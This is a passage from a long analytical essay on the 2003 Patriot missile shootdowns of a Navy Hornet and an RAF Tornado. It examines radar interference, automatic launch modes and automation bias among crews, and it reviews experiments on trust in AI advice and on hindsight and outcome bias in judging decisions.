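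The Air Force also maintained that the pilot had not known whose radar it was. Other airmen were less apologetic. An article about the clash on the website Trench Art quotes an F-16 pilot who was glad the Army had "one radar they can't target us with any more". The article draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, *The Unseen War*, which reports that many allied pilots feared Patriot more than any Iraqi missile. Several had manoeuvred violently or called a radar-control aircraft to make a battery break its lock.

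This was the second warning in two days that Patriot was treating friendly aircraft as enemies. It also showed that aircrews had no quick way to talk to a battery that was targeting them. The lessons-learned briefing later recommended direct communication between air-defence controllers and aircraft.

### The Hornet

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18 Hornets returning to their carrier after a mission near Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. Below, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north. Before the war, intelligence officers had predicted that Iraq would fire missiles with chemical warheads at troops in this area.

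The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events from Central Command's published summary. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi ballistic missile and notified the Information Coordination Center, the battalion's command post for air defence, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the supposed missile was heading for them and the unit they were defending.

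Each report strengthened the others, and the summary describes the soldiers at all three places as "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same hostile missile. The second battery fired two Patriot missiles. White radioed that he had seen the launches. He tried to evade the missiles, but they reached him within ten seconds. The other Hornet returned safely.

The soldiers' growing confidence would have been reasonable if the batteries' errors had been independent. Suppose each battery misidentified one friendly aircraft in a thousand as a missile. If those errors were independent, both batteries would misidentify the same aircraft about once in a million. But if every error in one battery also occurred in the other, both would be wrong about one aircraft in a thousand, and the second report would add nothing. Batteries of the same type, tracking the same aircraft and exchanging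 data, were probably closer to the second case.

### How two radars can produce a false missile

The Washington Post noted that the summary did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had criticised Patriot since the 1991 Gulf War, proposed in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that the batteries' radars had interfered with each other.

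A radar measures distance by timing an echo. The computer multiplies the delay by the speed of light and halves the result, because the pulse has travelled out and back. If a second radar nearby is operating in the same mode, one of its pulses can also bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar. The first radar's computer then treats this pulse as an echo of its own and calculates the wrong distance. The error is

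(c × Δt + ΔR) / 2

where c is the speed of light, Δt is the difference between the times at which the two radars sent their pulses, and ΔR is the difference between the lengths of the two paths.

In Postol's example, the second pulse arrives a tenth of a millisecond late. Light covers 30 kilometres in that time, or 15 kilometres each way, so a false target appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft on the same line of sight. If the aircraft were 20 kilometres from the radar and nine kilometres up, the false target would be 35 kilometres away and almost 16 kilometres up. If the aircraft were crossing the radar's view at 0.85 times the speed of sound, the false target would seem to cross at about 1.5 times the speed of sound. Postol calculated that at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, the false target's height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range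 ballistic missile.

This is a good explanation for tracks that match no real object, but it does not fully account for White's death. An interceptor sent to Postol's false target would fly towards empty sky, but the two interceptors hit an aircraft. MIT Technology Review reports that Postol also argued that the system matched false targets with real aircraft nearby. No published evidence shows that this happened over Karbala.

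Riggs's reporting also suggests two separate problems. The soldiers he accompanied usually saw missile tracks where there was nothing, but sometimes the screen showed a real friendly aircraft as a missile. Interference might explain both, or the system might have misclassified the real aircraft, as it did the Tornado.

Investigators of the Hornet case had less evidence than the British board, which had witness statements and the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder. According to Riggs, none of the Patriot battalion's data recorders was working that night.

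### Who ordered the launch?

The Washington Post wrote that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* is less direct. According to the summary, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and the launch followed. The investigators also found that somebody had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status", but the summary does not name the person or the procedure.

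Riggs's unnamed sources said that an officer in the command centre told the second battery, Echo, to make its launchers ready. Because of the system's settings, that order started an automatic sequence that fired two interceptors. The operators could have pressed a tab to see whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone looked.

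If this account is right, nobody separately decided to fire. The officer may have meant to prepare the battery but in effect fired it. After White's death, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic launch mode. That fits this account, though the F-16 incident had given them another reason to do so. Without recordings or a fuller report, the question remains open. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

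### Why the first loss did not prevent the second

Soon after the Tornado shootdown, Group Captain Simon Dobb, a British commander, said that the Americans had quickly re-evaluated Patriot's rules of engagement. UPI reported him saying that he could "categorically assure" his crews that no battery would engage them by mistake. Ten days after the Tornado crew died, a Patriot missile shot down White's Hornet and killed him.

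Tighter rules on self-defence might have protected another Tornado, but not White. The battery that shot down the Tornado had fired at what it took for an anti-radiation missile aimed at its radar. Echo Battery fired at what looked like a ballistic missile, the main threat Patriot was there to stop. Commanders could tighten the self-defence rules fairly easily, but they could not restrict fire at ballistic missiles without exposing the troops below. Riggs saw no change to the rules in the battalion he was with, although he had left Echo Battery by the time it shot down the Hornet.

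The early diagnosis, which blamed the Tornado's crew or transponder, was also misleading. It implied that pilots needed to check their equipment, but if Patriot was misidentifying friendly aircraft as missiles, even a pilot with perfect equipment was at risk. Dennis White, the Hornet pilot's father, told Riggs that his son's only warning had been the news that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado. In his last e-mail home, the son described the air routes meant to keep pilots clear of the batteries.

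The Army had evidence of the wider problem before the invasion. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, and an Army report that Riggs quotes concluded that sharing this experience could have minimised the problem. Douglas found that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan had not told each other about such anomalies. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), a Military.com article about Riggs's findings, adds that soldiers often had only faulty mobile phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real.

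Patriot had also failed in 1991. Ding describes a timing error that made the computer lose track of incoming missiles after running for a long time. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it. An Iraqi missile then got through at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers.

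A general warning about false tracks might not have saved White, though. The soldiers in Riggs's battalion already knew that the screen could be wrong, and according to his sources this track looked more credible than any false one they had seen. Doubt could also be dangerous. When another battery shot down the first Iraqi missile of the war, on 20 March, a soldier at the controls at first wondered whether it was real. Crews needed a quick way to tell real missiles from false tracks, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for them to practise on.

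The day after the Hornet was shot down, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre, and its officers had the authority to fire, but they no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, but if one had been a missile, many people might have died because the battery did not fire.

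### Stress, command, rules and ambiguity

Stress explains much less of the Tornado shootdown than of the Vincennes case. On the cruiser, men reported a descent that their displays did not show. The Patriot crew correctly read a display that was wrong, and they also made the IFF query. Fear may have discouraged them from waiting, but they had already been trained to fire early, so a calm crew could well have done the same.

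Stress may have played a larger part in the Hornet shootdown. Echo's crew thought a missile, perhaps with a chemical warhead, would hit them within seconds. The other Hornet, flown by White's squadron commander, offers a rough comparison, because a Patriot screen also began showing it as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, received an order to launch. Its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire.

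Alpha's crew were also in a war and faced the same symbol, but they had more time and their position was less exposed. As on the Vincennes, the difference suggests that a short deadline mattered more than combat in general. Some of Echo's soldiers may have had no time to look at the data that would have corrected them, rather than misreading it.

Aggressive command explains neither shootdown well. No officer pressed the Patriot crew to fire on the Tornado, and the crew had no contact with headquarters quick enough for an officer there to do so. The command centre's order did push the Hornet engagement forward, but its officers were hurrying because they believed a missile was about to hit American troops, not because they were looking for a fight. Alpha's officers also showed that an order to launch did not make firing inevitable.

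Commanders bear more responsibility for what they arranged beforehand. They had allowed a battery to operate alone beneath a route used by friendly aircraft, and the Army's training had rewarded speed. The lessons-learned briefing called for "every effort" to avoid such isolated batteries. It also found that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft.

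The rules of engagement explain the Tornado shootdown much better than they explain the downing of Flight 655. The Patriot crew followed rules that allowed them to fire on the basis of a steep descent and a silent transponder, though an innocent aircraft could have both. Once the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at them, they had little left to judge. In 1988, the rules left Captain Rogers to judge whether an aircraft showed hostile intent, and the captain of the Sides judged differently under the same rules.

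For that reason, the classification criteria deserve more of the blame than the permission to fire. Few people would object to a rule that lets soldiers shoot down a missile coming at them. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war. The rules therefore already gave a friendly aircraft considerable protection, which it lost when the computer misclassified it.

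UPI reported that Central Command said no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. Anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, so the threat to the battery looks remote. The crew could not have known this on the third night of the invasion, but their commanders were better able to estimate the danger and narrow the criteria accordingly.

The obvious alternative is for Patriot crews to wait longer before firing. A simulation presented in 1995, and described by UPI, found that a 60-second wait would reduce friendly fire by 86 per cent without letting any more hostile aircraft through. But the simulation concerned aircraft that had strayed from their routes. The crew that shot down the Tornado had only a minute to act, and a real missile would have arrived by the end of it. The missile that hit the radar near Najaf hurt nobody, so a crew that held fire might have lost its radar but survived.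 Holding fire would also have left the troops nearby without their defence against ballistic missiles.

The rules explain less about the Hornet shootdown, because investigators found a breach of procedure. The published finding is too brief to show whether following the missing step would have saved White. It might have if the step would have made someone check the target's speed, but probably not if it was only a formality between the battery and the centre.

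In the Tornado case, ambiguous evidence was enough to mislead a competent crew. Nothing the crew is known to have had would have distinguished the aircraft from a missile in time. The ambiguity came partly from broad criteria, a missing data link and a route planned without regard to the battery, all of which the coalition could change. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists later improvements of this kind, including satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that classified objects better.

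Whether the Patriot crew could have recognised the Hornet depends on what caused the false track. If the computer measured the aircraft correctly but mislabelled it, anyone who pressed the tab to check its speed could have seen that it was an aircraft. If the track came from interference of the kind Postol described, the displayed speed could also have been false, and checking it would have reinforced the mistake. Alpha Battery's officers checked the flight data for the other Hornet and did not fire, which slightly favours the first explanation.

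## How far automation bias explains the Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias explains the Patriot shootdowns better than it explains the loss of Flight 655. In both Patriot cases a computer wrongly reported a missile, and soldiers either acted on the report or failed to stop the system from acting on it. Two groups that studied the shootdowns for the US military concluded that the Army had taught its crews to trust the computer too much.

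The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that crews had been trained to trust the software. It thought this design would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, and it wanted operators to have more control over each engagement. It also reported that Mode IV, the encrypted IFF code, had performed very poorly, and that air-defence units shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The board cautioned that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes, so its findings are better evidence that crews trusted the system than that this trust caused either shootdown.

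### How crews learned to trust the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the branch had reached a point where such accidents could happen. He complained of a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot operators and of their "absolute trust in automation". John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory, had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. He and his colleagues read the boards of inquiry's papers, interviewed specialists and watched crews train.

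Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers and commanders had made years earlier. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) In his account, the designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, including noticing when the computer had misclassified a track. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes did so, but the developers never fully corrected the fault, and the Army did not account for it in training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors and never tested whether they could.

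The Army also prepared Patriot crews badly. Its board of inquiry criticised their training for its "rote drills" and thought the system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. A crew could qualify by carrying out set procedures correctly, without ever having to decide whether a symbol on the screen made sense. The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts at the batteries and the battalion command centres. Hawley concluded that all this had created the conditions for automation bias.

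The automatic mode left crews little chance to intervene. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked much lower, in airspace it shared with friendly aircraft, where the computer was more likely to misjudge what it had detected. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its practice after 1991, when Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each step. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn et al.) reports that Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

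Vane had asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of work. When a machine does nearly everything and is nearly always right, the people watching it check less, lose track of the wider situation and take longer to step in. This may well describe how the crews lost track of friendly aircraft around them. It fits the decision to fire less well, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were watching for missiles, saw the symbol and queried it by IFF.

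Hawley had warned of most of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so his diagnosis is not simply hindsight. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. But Hawley concedes that psychologists can predict the kinds of error that automation will produce much better than their number or timing, so we can't use his warning to judge how much the crew's trust in the automation contributed to either shootdown.

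### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Trusting the computer can make sense in one war and be dangerous in another, even if the computer is equally accurate in both. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot recognises every real missile but mistakes one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile. The table compares the numbers of missiles and friendly flights in an invented mass attack with those in Iraq.

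| | Mass missile attack (invented) | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | 500 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| Correct alarms | 500 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 0.2% | 82% |

In general, the share of alarms that are correct is

dM / (dM + fF)

where M is the number of missiles, F the number of friendly flights, d the fraction of missiles the computer recognises and f the fraction of friendly flights it mistakes for missiles. With nine missiles and 41,000 flights, even a computer that recognised every missile would be right more often than wrong only if it misclassified fewer than one friendly flight in about 4,600.

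Patriot crews fired at eleven targets in the war, and two were friendly aircraft. Hawley calls this 18 per cent rate unacceptable. Ding gets 25 per cent by adding the American F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar. The battery did not fire in that case, so 18 per cent is the better figure for the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly.

The share of engagements that were mistakes is a poor measure of how careless the crews were, because it depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles and Patriot crews had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.4 per cent of engagements. Measured against the 41,000 flights, two mistakes is about one in 20,000.

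The Defense Science Board also pointed to the number of chances for error, putting the possible observations of flights by Patriot units in the millions. The coalition had some 60 Patriot units in the region. If each had observed every flight once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations, and a failure rate of one in a million would have been enough to produce two or three shootdowns. The real number is unknown because many flights never came within range of most batteries, while others passed the same battery more than once.

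The odds that the threat was real were even lower for anti-radiation missiles, which is what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought it faced. All nine enemy missiles were ballistic, and the only anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot radar during the war came from an American F-16.

A crew could know all this and still be right to fire. The illustration has 41 false alarms for every nine real ones. If the crew can learn nothing more about the target, firing at every alarm kills fewer people than ignoring them all, provided that a missile that gets through would kill, on average, more than 4.6 times as many people as a mistaken shot. If a mistaken shot would kill an aircraft's crew of two, the threshold is about nine deaths, and the missile that hit Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 people. These numbers are therefore a better reason to give crews a quick way to check an alarm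 than to tell them to hold fire.

### What could the crews have checked?

A crew shows automation bias only if it could have checked other evidence. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), this means that someone with the right expertise could have recognised the evidence with proper effort. Evidence that poor design or an unreasonable workload puts out of practical reach does not count. The paper defines weak automation bias as neglecting to look at accessible evidence, which it treats as a form of negligence, and strong automation bias as looking at the evidence and following the machine anyway.

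In one clear case of automation bias, an automated checklist in a flight simulator told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

Jovchevski and colleagues also cite the Patriot shootdowns as examples of automation bias, arguing that operators followed the computer's classification even though they had seen that some displays were wrong. But under their definition, the crews would have needed evidence that the system was wrong about the particular target, and knowing that it sometimes makes mistakes is not enough.

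The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little information with which to check the system's classification. They had no data link, and the one check they are known to have made, the IFF query, seemed to confirm that the target was a missile. Hawley writes that they had less than ten seconds to decide, while the Ministry of Defence gives a figure of one minute. The two figures may measure different intervals, but even a minute would have been little use to a crew with nothing else to consult. Ding likewise doubts that more experienced operators would have had the time or information to overrule the system.

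Accounts of the Hornet shootdown differ on whether an operator decided to fire at all. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 report by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy. According to Lewis, the operator approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". If that information could have exposed the mistake, this was weak automation bias.

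Hawley's 2017 account agrees instead with Riggs's unnamed sources that an order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. Hawley adds that the order undid this precaution. In this version, the tactical director, the officer who gave the order, mainly misjudged what the system would do next, although he had apparently accepted its classification too.

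Both men had good access to information, since Lewis had briefed the Defense Science Board's task force on Patriot's performance and Hawley's team had studied the inquiry papers. Hawley's account is somewhat more likely to be right because it is more detailed and Riggs's sources support it.

Hawley also attributes the false track to interference between radars, as Postol had suggested. He says the missile fired at it could have hit an aircraft because it was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it approaches the target. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to detect, but White's Hornet was nearby. In 2007 he had described the Hornet simply as misclassified. The later explanation weakens the case for automation bias, because checking the figures on the screen might not have exposed the mistake.

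The Army's board of inquiry was harsher. It found that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, since the director had only seconds to use whatever evidence he had.

### The false alarms that crews rejected

We can't judge from the two shootdowns alone whether Patriot crews believed the computer too readily, because we would also need to know how often they disbelieved it. If their screens showed only two false missiles during the war, the crews fired at both, but if the screens showed a hundred, the crews rejected 98 of them.

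There were certainly more than two encounters, and Alpha Battery and later Echo Battery held fire in some of them. Echo's restraint is little evidence of how its crew had behaved before, because by then they knew White had been shot down. The frequent radar locks that pilots feared suggest that many other encounters ended harmlessly, but a radar can lock on to an aircraft without the crew seriously considering whether to fire.

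The published investigations concentrate on the fatal engagements and do not count the false alarms or the crews' responses to them. They can show that some soldiers trusted the computer when it was wrong, but not that Patriot crews usually did, or that better-trained crews would have rejected more of the false tracks.

### Trust as an order

Hawley identified automation bias but warned against blaming the crews too much, as they had done what the Army trained them to do. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he adds that his team's assessment found no real surprises, since earlier research had suggested that this kind of training and equipment might lead to such errors.

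This makes it less clear whose bias it was. If instructors tell a soldier to trust the system and official guidance makes automatic engagement the default, he may simply be doing his job when he defers to it. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish automation bias from deference that an institution produces, as when doctors follow a prescribing system because they could lose their licence for departing from it. Similarly, if commanders use standing procedures to tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to the commanders in *What is Human in Judgment?*.

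Training can arguably create a bias, since a crew that has stopped asking whether a symbol is plausible is reasoning badly even if it was taught to do so. But in that case the bias is only the last step in the explanation, and other soldiers from the same course would probably have made the same mistake. Retraining or punishing the individuals involved would do little to prevent another such mistake.

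*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn and colleagues, extends the idea of bias to whole organisations by comparing how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis. The two systems offered similar settings, but the services used them differently. The paper describes the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards the human. In the Navy, several qualified sailors took part in identifying each aircraft and could do it by hand even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual also warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly.

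The authors point out that neither approach prevented a fatal mistake. The comparison can't show which was safer, because the two services had different missions and the shootdowns were 15 years apart. The Navy manual also dates from three years after Flight 655 was shot down, so it is only indirect evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned.

One passage in that manual suggests that distrusting equipment may not help much by itself. It tells the crew to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and the contact has not given the correct IFF response. The Patriot crew drew much the same conclusion when the Tornado gave no IFF response. Knowing that IFF can fail protects a friendly aircraft only if the crew can identify it some other way or has permission to wait.

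### An experiment with West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested whether future officers are unusually prone to follow a machine's bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or enemy. The study compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

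Participants did five untimed practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

The researchers' main comparison used the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). Those totals include rounds in which the advice was correct. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's would follow it, after adjusting for age, sex,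 practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

The cadets rejected correct advice 44.4 per cent of the time, and the public 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate algorithm aversion, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who rightly kept that answer may have counted as rejecting good advice. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would have received AI advice in about 524 rounds, which is close to the 516 in the analysis.

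The authors think military education may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public, but the study can't establish this. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. The difference in following bad advice remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the cadets also took part three years later, when more people had used AI.

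The time limits were as short as some estimates of what a Patriot crew had, but the task differed in more important ways. The cadets studied the evidence and made their own judgement before they received the AI's advice. A Patriot crew saw the computer's conclusion first and had no picture of the target to compare it with. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether people abandon a judgement they have already made, whereas Patriot crews are criticised for never making one. Nobody had ordered the cadets to trust the AI, either, and they lost nothing if they wrongly rejected its advice. A Patriot crew could have died if it wrongly dismissed a missile.

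Real pressure might affect the size of errors more than their frequency. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from AI. In 38 of 560 estimates, about 7 per cent, they replaced a correct assessment with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors considerably larger. These experts had also formed their own view first, so the same limitation applies when using the study to explain Patriot.

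The cadet experiment gives some reason to doubt that soldiers are naturally inclined to defer to machines. If they are not, the Army's training, orders and equipment become more likely explanations for the trust that Hawley found among Patriot crews.

### What the Army changed

Hawley's team made two main recommendations in October 2004. The Army should redesign Patriot's automation and chain of command so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and it should give crews the expertise to make them. Hawley defined expertise as the ability to think through an unfamiliar situation, which takes years of practice on difficult cases, not more hours of the same drills. In 2017 he added that crews need to learn from experience when to trust the system, and that developers should let users influence a design while there is still time to change it.

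The Army found it easier to change the equipment. It added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from firing until an operator explicitly consents. If Hawley's account of the Hornet is right, the setting might have saved White, because the order to ready the launchers would not have been enough to fire them. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had chosen to fire. The Army also taught operators how to query the computer's classifications, but according to Hawley it did not lengthen their training much and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they were proficient.

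Hawley thought that a later test of new Patriot software, written partly to correct the faults seen in Iraq, still produced far too many mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft. He saw many of the same human errors as in 2003. But he also found that the Army had trained the test crews badly, and he acknowledged that nobody can tell whether the results of a test with badly trained crews reflect the crews or the system. The test therefore could not show how much of the problem was misplaced trust and how much was bad classification.

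Brookings reports that, by about 2020, the Army's manual allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews could still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually did. The restriction would not have covered the Tornado or the Hornet, because Patriot had reported a missile in both cases.

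## Experiments on judging a decision after its outcome is known

Anyone accused of a fatal error can object that the investigators are judging with hindsight. Hawley made this objection on behalf of the tactical director in the Hornet case. Its strength depends on how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgements, which psychologists have measured by giving different people the same story with different endings.

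### How likely an event seems afterwards

Baruch Fischhoff began this research as a doctoral student in Jerusalem. He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor was one influence. Her book examined how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander there for missing warnings hidden among irrelevant signals.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of Fischhoff's 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, but each group got a different ending, so three of the four believed something false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each of the four endings.

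Students who did not know how the war ended gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57 per cent. False endings had the same effect. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that result at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who did not know the ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students rated an ending as more likely if they believed it had happened. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The odds rose most for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand, as the destruction of an airliner would have.

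Such a rise need not be a mistake, since news of a Gurkha victory might teach a reader something about mountain warfare. Fischhoff therefore ran two further experiments in which this learning should not have mattered. In one, he told 80 students how the events had ended but asked them to answer as if they did not know. Their estimates for the endings they had been told were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the other, 94 students had to guess the answers of people who had not known the ending. Students who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. An investigator has much the same task when he tries to work out what a crew should have expected.

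Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online register of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary, and an effect of half of one is usually considered medium-sized. The failures, in 2024 and 2025, both came from projects that also studied depressive symptoms. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The bias is probably real, but the failures are a reason not to treat Fischhoff's figures as a fixed correction to apply to an inquiry.

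### The same decision with a different ending

A reviewer can know exactly how risky a decision was and still condemn it because it turned out badly. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated this outcome bias by giving 20 undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions, along with the probabilities the doctor had known. In one case, a doctor decided to do a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from it.

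The students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated the successful version higher 44 per cent of the time and the failed version higher 9 per cent of the time. The remaining ratings were equal, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

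Students might have suspected that the doctor knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with simple gambles, in which there was nothing more to know. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated his choice higher if they learned that the gamble would have failed.

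Baron and Hershey asked eight people in the first experiment whether outcomes should have counted in judging the decisions. Seven said no, although they had given the successful decisions higher ratings. A much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), tested 692 people and found the effect again. Each participant saw only one version of a case, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer.

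Accident investigators are usually specialists, who might be better than other people at judging a decision separately from its result. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 112 practising anaesthetists. They took 21 real cases in which a patient was harmed and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist judged one version of each case without knowing the purpose of the study.

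The severity of the injury affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they changed a permanent injury to a temporary one. Of these groups, these reviewers are the closest to a military board of inquiry, because they knew the work well and were judging standards they had to meet themselves.

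Reviewers who agree with each other may still share the same bias. Cooper, in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, summarises Cheney's talk on how often pairs of experts agreed about the same insurance claim. They agreed only slightly when the injury was temporary and fairly well when it was permanent. The better agreement could mean only that both experts were more inclined to find fault after a severe injury. Officers who read the same file and reach the same verdict on a shootdown may likewise agree partly because they all know about the deaths.

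### Military judges

Courts have long tried to exclude hindsight from judgements about combat. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of charges over the devastation of northern Norway. He had argued that he needed to slow a Soviet advance, which never came. According to the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), the judges thought it wrong to question his decision with hindsight and looked at the situation as he had seen it.

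Military officers do not easily follow that rule. Lipshitz (1989), in *Either a medal or a corporal*, had Israeli officers evaluate a decision by someone who either obeyed his orders or disobeyed them for a good reason, and who either succeeded or failed. The officers thought the successful decisions were more justified and reached by a better process, although only the result differed. Lipshitz and Barak (1995), in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*, again tested Israeli officers and found that failure lowered their ratings more than success raised them.

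Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, studied how people judge whether an attack was lawful. Under the law, investigators must consider only what the commander could have known at the time. Furze (2019) describes the experiment in *How do you judge tough military decisions?* One of its three invented cases drew on a 2009 American air strike, requested by a German force, on two stolen fuel tankers in Afghanistan. The real strike killed up to 142 people, most of them civilians. Some participants learned that civilians had died in the invented attack, and others learned that none had.

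Broude and Levy found the bias in all four groups they tested. Australian officers resisted it better than most, and Israeli students who had served in combat resisted it best. Levy attributed this to expertise, but it could also be that people who have fought sympathise with a commander who had to decide quickly.

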